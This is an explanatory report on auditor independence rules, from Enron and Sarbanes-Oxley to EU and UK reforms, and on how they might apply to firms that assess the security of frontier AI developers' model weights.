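# Auditor independence rules and the firms that assess AI developers' security

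## Why does it matter who checks an AI developer's security?

Auditor independence rules limit what else an accounting firm may do for a company whose financial statements it audits. Investors cannot go through the company's books themselves, so the firm does it for them and gives an opinion. That opinion loses its value if the firm has reasons to please the company. The US Congress tightened the rules after the energy company Enron collapsed, passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit.

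A similar conflict can arise when firms assess the security of artificial intelligence (AI) developers. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, hold files that criminals and foreign governments would like to copy. Regulators, insurers and customers want to know how well developers guard those files, so they need assessors, which are firms or bodies that judge an organization's cybersecurity and report a conclusion others rely on. An assessor may also be paid to advise the same developer or repair its defenses, and policymakers have to decide whether to forbid doing both.

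*Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, presents financial audit as the obvious comparison for AI. Some of the enthusiasm for this comparison comes from an interested party, the accounting firm PwC, which recommended financial reporting as the "gold standard" in a comment that NTIA drew on. Still, in both fields, management makes claims that the people relying on them cannot check.

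### What there is to steal

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The developer stores them in a file that can run to terabytes. RAND, a US research organization, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief would go for this file first because it condenses everything that went into training, including the data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing. The computing reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids all of that, but still needs the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which it may be possible to work out from the weights. The thief also needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for about every 750 words.

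Someone who steals a model also escapes the developer's safeguards, because the developer can refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse only while the model runs on machines it controls. The developer also can't take back a stolen copy. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

Governments have their own reasons to want a model's weights. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, plan mainly for a developer close to automating AI research. A model that can do such research might improve its successors quickly, so a rival state would have strong incentives to obtain it or keep others from having it. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds more direct dangers: faster offensive hacking and, if models gain similar abilities in biology, new pandemics.

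RAND sorts defenses into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker they should stop. SL1 should stop an amateur with a few days and $1,000, and SL2 a lone professional with several weeks and $10,000. SL3 covers criminal groups of about ten experts with $1 million, as well as disgruntled insiders. SL4 covers a standard operation by a leading state agency, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million. SL5 covers the few top-priority operations of the most capable states, each with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) restated these definitions, added a parallel scale for research secrets, and relabeled the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level".

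A developer must reach SL5 to resist a top-tier state attacker. The definition of SL5 is cautious, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers, whereas an SL4 system "can likely thwart" them. In mid-2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Its SL5 benchmark requires eight independent layers of defense, compared with two at SL3, and storage on a network with no outside connection, except for weights in production use. Thiergart and colleagues would also physically limit how much data can leave the enclosure that holds the weights, so that a thief who beats every other defense still cannot get the file out. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

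It is hard to tell how secure AI developers have become. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates from the outside that frontier companies are at roughly SL3, which would leave them vulnerable to capable states. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, also had to give a personal estimate, because nobody states the real levels publicly.

AI developers also have some financial reason to prefer an assessor who is satisfied with less protection. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to society rather than to the company paying for it.

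### Why outsiders cannot check for themselves

Much of the detail about a developer's security has to stay secret, because a public description of how it guards its weights would help attackers. RAND accepts that security teams hold information they cannot responsibly share. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) agree, and add that the details need expert interpretation anyway. They conclude that publishing more will not be enough, and propose that third parties with deep access to confidential information verify developers' safety and security claims. (They call this auditing, meaning an assessment of practices, not accounts.) They also think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of other industries. Even ambitious plans can keep some self-checking, however. Thiergart and colleagues adapt the US government's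 rules for secure facilities, but give the power to accredit to the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager.

A developer can't safely let everyone inspect its systems, because access is itself a risk. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* covers a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank. It notes that an attacker can use even low-level access to a model for reconnaissance. A developer therefore has good reason to admit few outsiders, and everyone else must rely on what those few report.

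The absence of a reported theft also doesn't show that a developer's defenses are good, because its weights may have been stolen without anyone noticing or disclosing it. False accounts tend to surface eventually, since a company that reports cash it does not have will at some point miss a payment. But an advanced attacker can copy a model's weights without altering the original, as SecurityWeek pointed out, so the owner may never notice. RAND found that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

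This removes a check on the assessor as well as on the developer. An auditor who approves false accounts risks exposure when the company fails, but a quiet attacker may get past a weak defense without anyone learning that the assessor was wrong to approve it.

The assessor also has considerable room for judgment. RAND offers its benchmarks as guidance and says they are not a compliance regime. The experts it consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Two competent assessors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same defenses in good faith, which means a firm can favor its client without writing anything plainly false.

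The assessor also has to check the parts of security that are hard to grade. RAND lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and tampered hardware, and strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. The outside checks that developers had bought by late 2025 were much narrower. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that these were mostly tests of particular model capabilities and safeguards, plus general security certificates. Safeguards in a model's behavior do not protect against someone who copies the weights.

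### Advising, fixing and judging

Key management, one part of a developer's defenses, illustrates the three kinds of work involved. Encryption makes the weights unreadable without a digital key, so whoever controls the keys determines who can read the weights. A key-management system stores the keys, restricts which people and machines may use them, and logs each use. RAND places such a system among the basics, at SL2.

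Suppose a developer hires a security firm to plan a system for managing its keys. The firm recommends where to store the keys, who should approve their use, and how staff could recover a key in an emergency. This is consulting, which means advising an organization on how to design or run its defenses.

Some months later, a test reveals that an administrator can trigger the emergency recovery alone, and so can anyone who steals that administrator's password. The firm rewrites the procedure to require two people and installs the new version. This work is called remediation, which means fixing weaknesses or building the controls that fix them.

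The following year, an insurer asks for evidence that the developer meets SL3. The developer hires the same firm to assess its defenses, including key management, and report whether they are good enough. The developer could judge the firm's earlier advice for itself and reject it if it was poor, but the insurer has only the assessment report to rely on.

The firm's reviewers now reach the emergency recovery procedure, which is an alternative route to the keys. RAND's SL5 benchmark bars any such route, but the lower levels are less strict, so the reviewers have to judge how dangerous this one is. If they decide it is a security hole, they must say in writing that their colleagues designed it, that the client paid for it twice, and that the insurer has reason to be concerned.

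### The five threats to independence

Accountants have standard terms for these problems. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), lists five threats to independence. The code is the international code of ethics for accountants, set by a standards board called IESBA. It has one part for audits and reviews and another for other assurance work, so it already covers independence beyond financial statements. Many security engineers aren't covered because the code is written for accountants, but the same threats apply readily to their work.

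| Threat | What it means | Example from security |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Money or another benefit from the client colors the judgment. | The firm softens a finding because it hopes to win the developer's monitoring contract. |
| Self-review | The firm judges its own earlier work too kindly. | Reviewers pass the key-recovery procedure that their colleagues designed. |
| Advocacy | The firm promotes the client's position until it loses its objectivity. | The firm tells lawmakers on the developer's behalf that its defenses are sound, then assesses them. |
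| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the firm too trusting. | The lead reviewer takes an old colleague's word that staff destroyed the retired keys. |
| Intimidation | Pressure frightens the firm out of acting independently. | The developer hints that it will switch assessors unless a finding disappears. |

One relationship can create several threats at once, as Dhillon notes in an open textbook based on the Australian version of the code. The key-management firm, for example, reviews its own design, would like more design work, and has engineers who have spent a year alongside the developer's staff. If the developer is a large customer and threatens to leave, the firm could lose more than one assessment fee.

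Of the five threats, only self-review depends on the firm judging its own earlier work. The other four can affect a firm that sells only assessments, although consulting tends to make them worse by increasing the money at stake and the time the firm and its client spend together.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

A firm is independent in fact if it is unbiased, and independent in appearance if it has no ties that would make a reasonable outsider doubt that it is unbiased. A firm can have one kind of independence without the other. The key-management firm might assign strict reviewers who grade their colleagues' design as they would grade a stranger's, but the insurer would still have reason to doubt their impartiality. A firm with no other business with the developer might grade it leniently because the lead reviewer admires the company, and outsiders would have no reason to suspect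 the bias.

Bias is a state of mind, so independence rules have to rely largely on appearances. Accountants use what IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code* (2022) calls the "reasonable and informed third party test", in which the accountant asks how such a person would see a threat to independence. This test matters especially for the security of model weights, because an insurer cannot inspect the defenses and learns little from the absence of a known theft. The assessor's ties to the developer are one of the few things the insurer could examine, but often it cannot examine those either and so lacks the information the test requires. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant confidential access under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

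There are drawbacks to barring a firm from judging defenses that it advised on or fixed. The firm that designed a key-management system knows it better than a newcomer will, and each new firm with access gives attackers another route in. People with the right skills are probably scarce too. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for an elite outside team to test the defenses with access to design and code, and at SL4 the testers need experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. Developers would also want people with that background to design their defenses.

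## What did Enron and Arthur Andersen show about auditors who also consult?

Enron was a Houston energy company that had moved from pipelines and power plants into trading energy contracts. It was the seventh-largest public company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms. Andersen also advised Enron on its accounting and did much of its internal auditing, the checking that a company normally does for itself. There is strong evidence that Andersen ended up judging its own work, but it is much harder to show that consulting fees made it lenient.

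### What Enron paid

Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), about $25 million of this was for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and consulting fees had first exceeded audit fees in 1999. In the press, the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Was Warned of Violations, Auditor Says* gave a total of $47.5 million, while CFO magazine mentioned consulting fees of $100 million a year, probably because it mistook a forecast for actual payments.

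In February 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They estimated that its fees could reach $100 million a year, as Fox News (2015) reported. An e-mail summarizing the meeting shows that they also discussed Enron's aggressive way of structuring deals and the conflict of interest of Andrew Fastow, its chief financial officer, who was running partnerships that did business with the company. They kept Enron because they thought they had the right people and processes to manage the risk.

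Andersen therefore knew that Enron was a risky client. Its internal reviews had rated Enron's risk "Maximum" in both 1999 and 2000 and noted transactions that put form over substance. Yet about a week after the e-mail, an Andersen partner told the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, that the firm would approve Enron's financial statements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*.

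### How a Raptor hid a loss

Fastow's partnerships helped Enron use "special purpose entities", which a company sets up as separate legal entities for particular deals. The accounting rules let Enron treat such an entity as independent if an outside owner controlled it and put in money equal to at least 3% of the entity's assets, with that money at risk throughout. Enron could then leave the entity's debts off its own balance sheet and record gains from trading with it.

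Four of these entities, known as the Raptors, caused much of the damage. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), from the directors' own investigators, explained how the Raptors worked. The simplified example below uses an invented value for the investment.

1. Enron owns shares in another company worth $100 million and wants protection in case they fall.
2. It sets up a Raptor and funds it mainly with Enron's own stock, or contracts to deliver that stock. Fastow's partnership LJM2 adds $30 million as the supposedly independent owner.
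3. The Raptor promises to pay Enron for any fall in the value of the shares. Such a contract is called a hedge.
4. The shares fall to $60 million. Enron has lost $40 million, but it records a $40 million gain on the hedge, so its reported profit stays the same.
5. To pay Enron, the Raptor has to draw on the stock that Enron gave it.

A real hedge passes losses to someone else, but Enron still bore its own losses because it had supplied most of the money that the Raptor would use to cover them. LJM2 took little risk, since it was to receive $40 million within six months for the $30 million it put in. In the second half of 2000, the Raptors accounted for $532 million of Enron's $650 million in reported pre-tax earnings.

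The arrangement could work only while Enron's stock held its value. When the stock and the investments both fell in late 2000 and early 2001, two Raptors could no longer cover what they owed. Enron faced a charge of more than $500 million, but avoided it by transferring contracts for more than $800 million of its own stock to the Raptors just before the quarter ended. Enron closed the Raptors in September 2001. The next month it announced a $544 million charge against earnings and cut shareholders' equity, the value left to its owners after debts, by $1.2 billion. It filed for bankruptcy less than seven weeks after that announcement.

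### Andersen's advice and its internal audit work

Andersen advised on the Raptors from their creation to their closure, for about $1.3 million. Powers and colleagues found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on the LJM partnerships and an earlier entity called Chewco, on top of its regular audit fees. Andersen had also recommended the accounting method behind the $1.2 billion cut in equity, and later decided that the method broke accounting rules. This was a very direct self-review threat, because Andersen's auditors could not reject the accounting without rejecting their own firm's advice.

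The advice cost little compared with the $52 million that Enron paid Andersen in 2000 alone. A limit on total consulting might therefore have allowed it, while a rule against auditors designing the transactions they audit would have prohibited it.

Frontline's *Letter from Kenneth Lay* describes how Andersen's staff moved into Enron's building and took over much of the internal audit work, the checking that Enron's employees would usually do. Enron called this combination of internal and external auditing an "integrated audit". Its audit committee chairman, Robert Jaedicke, told Senate investigators that Enron benefited from having Andersen involved every day and helping to design complex transactions from the start. One director worried that Andersen might be too close to management, but most did not. At the Senate hearing, Michael Sutton, a former chief accountant of the Securities and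 Exchange Commission (SEC), called the integrated audit a "terrible idea".

Enron could also influence which Andersen partners checked its accounts. Carl Bass, a senior partner who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, lost his oversight role in March 2001 after Enron asked Andersen to remove him. The firm's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, had visited Enron's headquarters shortly before. Enron's directors told the Senate subcommittee that they hadn't known about the visit or the removal. This looks like the intimidation threat, which can arise even when a client buys only an audit.

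### The SEC's attempt to limit consulting in 2000

The SEC, which regulates US public companies, had tried to limit this kind of work a year before Enron collapsed. According to its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, consulting and similar services brought in about half of the Big Five's US revenue in 1999, up from 13% for the largest firms in 1981. Enron was still unusual, if its fee categories match the SEC's, because only 4.6% of the Big Five's public audit clients paid more for such services than for their audits in 1999.

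The SEC chairman, Arthur Levitt, proposed to bar auditors from selling several services to audit clients, including some internal audit work. The proposal drew nearly 3,000 comment letters. Some people wanted a total ban, while others wanted no rule on consulting. Arthur Andersen (2000) objected that the proposal would harm audits by cutting firms off from talent, knowledge and technology, and that its costs clearly exceeded its benefits. Capital News Service's *Mikulski Sarbanes Sent Letters Questioning Restrictions on Accounting Firms* (2002) reported that two Maryland senators had also questioned the plan. One was Paul Sarbanes, whose name is on the 2002 law that barred most of these services.

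Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, also wrote to SEC chairman Arthur Levitt in September 2000. He defended the integrated audit as cheaper and more efficient, and said he could not see how extending independent auditing could do harm. According to Frontline, David Duncan, the Andersen partner in charge of the Enron audit, had secretly co-written the letter with advice from Andersen's lobbyist.

The SEC compromised by listing particular services that would cost an auditor its independence, rather than imposing a total ban, and it narrowed several of the restrictions it had proposed. It also made most public companies disclose what they paid their auditors for non-audit services. The SEC called this a reasonable balance between the comments it had received, but Frontline says that pressure from Congress and the industry forced Levitt to retreat. The rule gave firms until August 2002, eight months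 after Enron went bankrupt, to comply with its new limits on internal audit work, as long as earlier standards allowed the work.

### The end of Andersen

The case that destroyed Andersen after the scandal concerned shredded documents. On October 12, 2001, Nancy Temple, a lawyer at the firm, e-mailed colleagues a reminder of its policy to keep essential audit papers and dispose of the rest. The SEC began asking Enron questions on October 17. On October 23, Duncan called an urgent meeting of his audit managers, and staff then shredded papers and deleted computer files. Temple told them to stop only on November 9, after Andersen had received a subpoena.

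At the House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing *Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel* (2002), the subcommittee chairman said in his opening remarks that scores of people had taken part in the destruction and that investigators had not found one who objected. Andersen itself reported the destruction, then fired Duncan and blamed him for it. But sources told CNN/Money (2002) that Michael Odom, a risk management partner at the firm, supported Duncan's account that the Houston office had acted after an e-mail from headquarters.

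Prosecutors indicted the whole firm in March 2002. They alleged that Andersen had also told staff in Portland, Chicago and London to destroy documents, according to a memo held by the SEC Historical Society (2002). A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction of justice in June, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that summer. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

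The reversal came too late to save the firm, because its clients and most of its staff had already left. The five large audit firms had become four: Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC. A large company that used one of them for its audit and another for consulting now had only two others to choose from.

Andersen's conviction and its reversal don't show whether consulting corrupted the audits, because the jury had to decide whether the firm obstructed an investigation. A firm that sold only audits could have done that too.

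### Was consulting the cause?

Andersen said Enron's executives had ruined the company through bad business decisions that its board approved. Andersen (2002) dismissed the Powers report as a "self-review" meant to protect the directors. It admitted an error of judgment over one partnership but said Enron had withheld vital information about another. It also said it had kept the audit committee fully informed and had objected to the message of Enron's press release on third-quarter 2001 earnings.

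Part of this defense holds up. Herbert Winokur, one of the report's three authors, had sat on Enron's board during the events, although he left the parts judging the board to the other two. The investigators could not compel outsiders to talk and had only limited access to Andersen's papers. They said Andersen had declined to speak with them about Chewco, while Andersen said it had offered its people and the committee had refused to cooperate. But the Senate investigators, who were independent of Enron and could issue subpoenas, criticized Andersen's double role too. Missing information also does not explain the Raptors well, since Andersen had advised on them throughout.

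Andersen also said the board had known about the key issues and had exercised control over the special purpose entities. The Senate investigators agreed that the board had known a great deal but found its oversight weak. At a meeting in February 1999, Andersen rated several of Enron's accounting practices as high risk, and Duncan wrote in his notes that many "push limits". No director objected or asked for a second opinion. Similar briefings followed once or twice a year until 2001. Jaedicke later said he did not recall hearing that the practices pushed limits, and said Andersen had usually expressed comfort with them. The Senate subcommittee also noted that Andersen had recommended no changes in 1999. A stronger board might have stopped Enron, but the board's weakness does not explain why Andersen approved accounts that worried its own partners.

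Weak accounting standards also played a part. Under the 3% rule, an entity could count as independent of Enron with only 3% of its funding from outside money at risk. Handwritten notes from a 2001 briefing record that accounting rules had not kept up with Enron's practices. But some of the deals broke even these lenient rules. Chewco never had the required 3%, and when Enron corrected its accounts for Chewco and LJM1, an earlier Fastow partnership, it cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by $508 million. Stricter standards would have removed some of Enron's excuses, but they would still have needed to be enforced.

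Another possible explanation is that auditors are lenient with former colleagues or with companies that might hire them. The SEC observed in 2000 that companies were increasingly hiring their auditors' partners and staff for senior jobs. Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, had come from Andersen, and he was supposed to review every deal with the LJM partnerships. Powers and colleagues found that he had interpreted this duty very narrowly. This history raises concern about familiarity, but it is weak evidence that his background influenced the audit. None of the Senate subcommittee's six findings mentions such hiring.

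Of the other explanations for Andersen's conduct, the audit fee is the hardest to separate from consulting. If Enron had bought no consulting, it would still have paid Andersen about $25 million in 2000, and the partner in charge would still have had a strong reason to keep the account. When Senator Susan Collins asked Jaedicke whether an auditor had ever told him that it was too close to management, he said no and added that such auditors "would not last very long", which would be just as true of a firm that only audits.

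The $27 million in consulting fees doubled what Andersen stood to lose, but no document shows a partner approving a transaction specifically to protect that money. At the February 2001 meeting, Andersen considered whether to keep Enron as a client at all, so the meeting cannot show which fees mattered more. A single case also cannot show what the same auditor would have done without the consulting, so researchers have had to compare many companies with different fees.

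The evidence that the advice itself created a conflict is stronger. Andersen helped design the Raptors and recommended accounting that it later had to disown, and it would have faced that conflict even if Enron had paid little for the work. An auditor with no part in the design could have rejected the Raptors without admitting its own mistake, though it would still have risked losing a $25 million audit fee.

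## What do the financial audit rules forbid?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars a firm from providing certain listed non-audit services to companies it audits. The firm may sell those services to other clients, and it may sell an audit client any other service if that company's audit committee approves.

The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* acknowledges that a compromise the SEC reached in 2000 already restricted many of the listed services, but with exceptions and qualifications. For example, the 2000 rule let auditors do up to 40% of a large client's internal audit work. Congress put the list into law, and the SEC then removed most of the exceptions in detailed rules that took effect in May 2003.

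### The nine banned services

Section 201 of the Act lists the forbidden services, and the SEC's *Commission Adopts Rules Strengthening Auditor Independence* (2003) defines each one. Congress did not match the services to particular threats, so the last column below does so using terms from the accountants' code of ethics.

| Banned service | Example | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | The firm keeps the client's ledgers and then audits them. | Self-review |
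| Designing or installing financial information systems | The firm builds the software that records the client's sales. | Self-review |
| Appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions | The firm estimates what a factory is worth, and the client puts that figure in its accounts. | Self-review |
| Actuarial services | The firm calculates how much the client owes in future pensions. | Self-review |
| Internal audit outsourcing | The firm takes over the client's own checks on its accounting, as Andersen did at Enron. | Self-review |
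| Management functions and human resources | A partner fills in as finance chief, or the firm recommends whom to hire for the job. | Self-review and familiarity |
| Broker, investment adviser or investment banking services | The firm promotes the client's shares to investors. | Advocacy and self-interest |
| Legal services | The firm acts as the client's lawyer in a contract dispute. | Advocacy |
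| Expert services unrelated to the audit | The firm gives an expert opinion to help the client win a lawsuit. | Advocacy |

The Act also lets the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which it created to oversee the auditors of public companies, add other services to the list.

The ban on management functions is broader than it sounds. An auditor may not make decisions for the client, supervise its staff or do ongoing monitoring for it. The auditor also may not search for candidates for senior jobs, check their references or negotiate with them on the client's behalf.

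The SEC still lets an auditor give its client some help. An auditor that finds a weak control during the audit may recommend an improvement, because the SEC treats such recommendations as part of the audit. It may help a client understand the methods and assumptions behind an actuarial figure, but may not calculate the figure. In a lawsuit, it may testify about facts and explain conclusions it reached in its own work, but may not argue the client's case as an expert.

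### The standard behind the list

The SEC's independence rule, Rule 2-01, begins with a general standard. The SEC will not accept an auditor as independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge objectively and impartially. An auditor can therefore lose its independence through a service or relationship that the rule does not specifically prohibit. This standard covers independence in appearance, and the rule separately requires the auditor to actually be capable of impartial judgment.

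An introductory note to the rule gives four principles that the SEC looks to first. An auditor should not:

- audit its own work
- act as the client's management or employee
- act as the client's advocate
- have interests that it shares with the client, or that conflict with the client's.

The last principle applies even when the auditor sells the client nothing. Ernst & Young (EY) audited the software company PeopleSoft while the two were in business together, selling and installing PeopleSoft's products. This gave EY a stake in PeopleSoft's success, whatever its auditors thought of the accounts. The resulting case ended with a six-month ban on EY taking new public audit clients, according to The Dig's *Auditor independence*.

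Rule 2-01 allows an exception to its bans on bookkeeping, financial systems, valuations, actuarial work and internal audit. The auditor may do the work if it is reasonable to conclude that the results will not be subject to audit procedures when the firm audits the client's financial statements. A firm could not install a client's billing software, because auditors would have to rely on the sales figures it produces. It could probably install a system for booking meeting rooms if the audit committee approved. The firm has to justify the exception, so in doubtful cases it must assume that the work is banned.

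This test depends on what the auditor examines: the financial statements and the controls over financial reporting. An audit firm might therefore be allowed to advise an AI developer on protecting its model weights, as long as the systems involved were separate from the developer's financial records and the audit firm made no decisions for management. The same advice would create a direct self-review threat if the firm were later hired to assess the security of those weights.

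An auditor must also be independent from the start of the period that the accounts cover, even if the client hires it later. A firm that installs a company's billing system in March generally cannot audit that year's accounts, even if it finishes the installation before bidding for the audit. Such rules create a look-back period, the time a firm must wait after consulting for a client before it may assess that client.

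### What the auditor may still sell

Tax work is the main service that an auditor may still sell to an audit client. The Act explicitly permits it, and the SEC lets auditors prepare tax returns, plan a client's taxes and give tax advice. Auditors may not represent a client in tax court or otherwise advocate for it in public.

This permission is hard to reconcile with the principle that auditors should not check their own work. A company's tax bill appears in its accounts, so an audit firm that advised on it may have to judge a figure it helped produce. The Dig describes this part of the Act as a vague compromise, which the PCAOB later had to clarify.

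Sections 201 and 202 require the audit committee to approve tax work and other permitted services in advance. The committee may do so through standing policies if they cover each service in detail and are designed to protect the auditor's independence. This takes the decision away from the managers whose accounts the auditor is checking. The rules still rely on directors to recognize a conflict, and the chairman of Enron's audit committee had seen Andersen's double role as a benefit.

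There is an exception for small amounts. The committee can approve a service late if it meets three conditions:

1. All such services together come to no more than 5% of what the client pays the auditor that year.
2. The company did not realize at the time that they were non-audit services.
3. Someone promptly tells the committee, and it approves them before the audit ends.

If a client pays its auditor $10 million in a year, the limit is $500,000. The exception waives only the need for advance approval, so an auditor still may not sell the client any bookkeeping.

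Companies must disclose to investors how much they paid their auditor for audit, audit-related, tax and other services, the audit committee's approval policies, and the share of fees that fell under the small-amount exception.

### Limits on partners and staff

Section 203 requires the lead partner and the concurring partner, who reviews the lead partner's work, to leave a client's audit after five years. The SEC also requires them to stay away for another five. Other significant audit partners must leave after seven years and stay away for two. Firms with fewer than five audit clients and fewer than ten partners can be exempt if the PCAOB reviews each of those audits at least every three years.

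The SEC also added a rule, addressing a conflict the Act did not cover, that an audit firm is not independent if it pays an audit partner for winning other work from the partner's audit client. The firm still earns money from any permitted services, but the partner who signs the audit opinion should have less reason to sell them.

Section 206 bars a firm from auditing a company if someone who worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year is now the company's chief executive, controller, chief financial officer or chief accounting officer, or holds an equivalent position. The SEC extended the rule to everyone who oversees financial reporting, including directors. It exempted junior staff who had spent ten hours or less on the audit, such as someone sent for a day to watch a client count its inventory.

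The "one-year" wait can be much longer than a year, or slightly shorter, because the SEC measures it by audit periods, which run from one annual filing to the next. In the SEC's example, a company files its reports on March 15, 2003, April 5, 2004 and March 10, 2005. Someone who last worked on the audit on March 24, 2003 cannot take a senior financial job there until March 11, 2005, almost two years later. Someone who stopped on April 5, 2004 could also start on March 11, 2005, after about 11 months.

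If a former auditor takes such a job too early, the accounting firm loses its independence and the company needs a new auditor. The rules make exceptions for conflicts that arise from an unforeseen merger and for rare emergencies. Before the Act, a standards board allowed a firm to keep the client if it took steps that effectively removed the risk.

### The PCAOB's rules and penalties

The PCAOB has independence rules of its own. In April 2003 it adopted the accounting profession's existing standards on an interim basis, and many of the independence standards are still in force. It later wrote Rules 3520 to 3526, which deal largely with tax work.

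| PCAOB rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 3520 | The firm must be independent of its audit client throughout the audit and engagement period. |
| 3521 | The firm may not charge an audit client a fee that depends on the result, such as a share of the tax it saves. |
| 3522 | The firm may not market, plan or endorse confidential or aggressive tax schemes for the client. |
| 3523 | The firm may not do personal tax work for people who oversee the client's financial reporting. |
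| 3524 | Before selling tax services, the firm must describe them to the audit committee in writing and discuss how they could affect its independence. |
| 3525 | The firm must do the same before selling services related to the client's controls over financial reporting. |
| 3526 | At least once a year, the firm must tell the audit committee in writing about any relationship that might reasonably bear on its independence. |

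Firms that audit public companies must register with the PCAOB. It inspects those with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose particular audits, examine the working papers and question the people who did the work. They also check how the firm monitors its own independence. The PCAOB publishes a report on each inspection, but withholds its criticisms of the firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

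The PCAOB can fine a firm, bar individuals from public company audits or cancel the firm's registration, which would end its public audit business. By law, the PCAOB must keep investigations confidential until they end in a settlement or final decision. According to the National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl said that firms try to "slow roll" these cases so that nothing becomes public for several years.

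The PCAOB gets most of its money from public companies and brokers rather than from audit firms. Companies and brokers were due to pay $306 million of its $362.1 million budget for 2026, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). The SEC approves that budget, appoints the board's members and can bring independence cases itself.

The SEC's 2019 case against PwC is especially close to the problem of security assessors. The SEC found that PwC had helped design and install software connected with an audit client's financial reporting, and had made decisions that belonged to the client's management. It also found that, in 19 engagements for 15 clients, PwC had not given audit committees the information Rule 3525 requires. PwC settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid about $7.9 million, of which $3.5 million was a penalty and the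 rest was forfeited fees and interest.

In March 2024, the PCAOB fined PwC $2.75 million over weaknesses in its quality controls for independence. Such fines are small for a firm that earns billions a year in the United States. The Dig says that regulators of either party rarely prosecute independence conflicts, and that investigations into banned tax services have typically ended quietly.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

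The European Union's rules are stricter in several respects. Its Audit Regulation, which has applied since 2016, covers listed companies, banks and insurers. It bans much the same services as the American rules, plus most tax work, although member countries may allow some tax and valuation services that have little effect on the accounts. It also bars a firm that designed a client's financial controls or financial information systems from auditing the following year's accounts. This look-back period makes sense because such systems stay in use after the designers leave.

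The EU also limits what an auditor can earn from the services it is still allowed to sell. After an auditor has sold these services to a client for three consecutive years, its fees for them in the next year may not exceed 70% of its average audit fee over those three years. If the audit fees were €9 million, €10 million and €11 million, the limit would be €7 million. Services that the law requires the auditor to provide do not count toward the limit.

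The cap reduces how much the auditor could lose by upsetting the client, but it does little to stop the auditor from reviewing its own work. If Enron's audit fees had stayed at the $25 million it paid in 2000, a 70% cap would have allowed $17.5 million in other fees, about three times what Andersen billed for its advice on Fastow's partnerships and Chewco.

The EU also requires companies to change their audit firm, normally after ten years, though countries can allow longer. In the United States, audit partners must rotate, but the firm can stay indefinitely. The PCAOB raised the idea of mandatory firm rotation in 2011 and later dropped it.

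The United Kingdom kept the 70% cap after leaving the EU, but replaced the list of banned services with a list of permitted ones. Since 2020, auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers have been allowed to sell them only the services on that list. Most of these services are required by law or closely tied to the audit. A new kind of consulting is therefore forbidden until the regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), adds it to the list. In the United States, a new service is allowed with approval unless it falls into a banned category or fails the general standard.

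The FRC also asked the four largest firms to separate their audit practices from the rest of their businesses by June 2024. Each practice has its own accounts and oversight board. Consulting should not subsidize audit partners' pay, so the total profit shared among them should not persistently exceed what the audit practice earns. The firms call this "operational separation", because audit and consulting remain in the same firm. It limits the influence of consulting across all of a firm's clients, whereas the American ban applies to one client at a time.

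A firm could also separate completely from its consulting arm. In *Auditor Independence and Ethical Responsibilities*, Munter (2022) wrote that some audit firms were considering selling their consulting arms, sometimes while keeping a stake in them. Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, reminded the firms that they would have to protect their independence throughout. EY planned the most ambitious split but abandoned it in 2023.

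### Where the rules stood in late 2026

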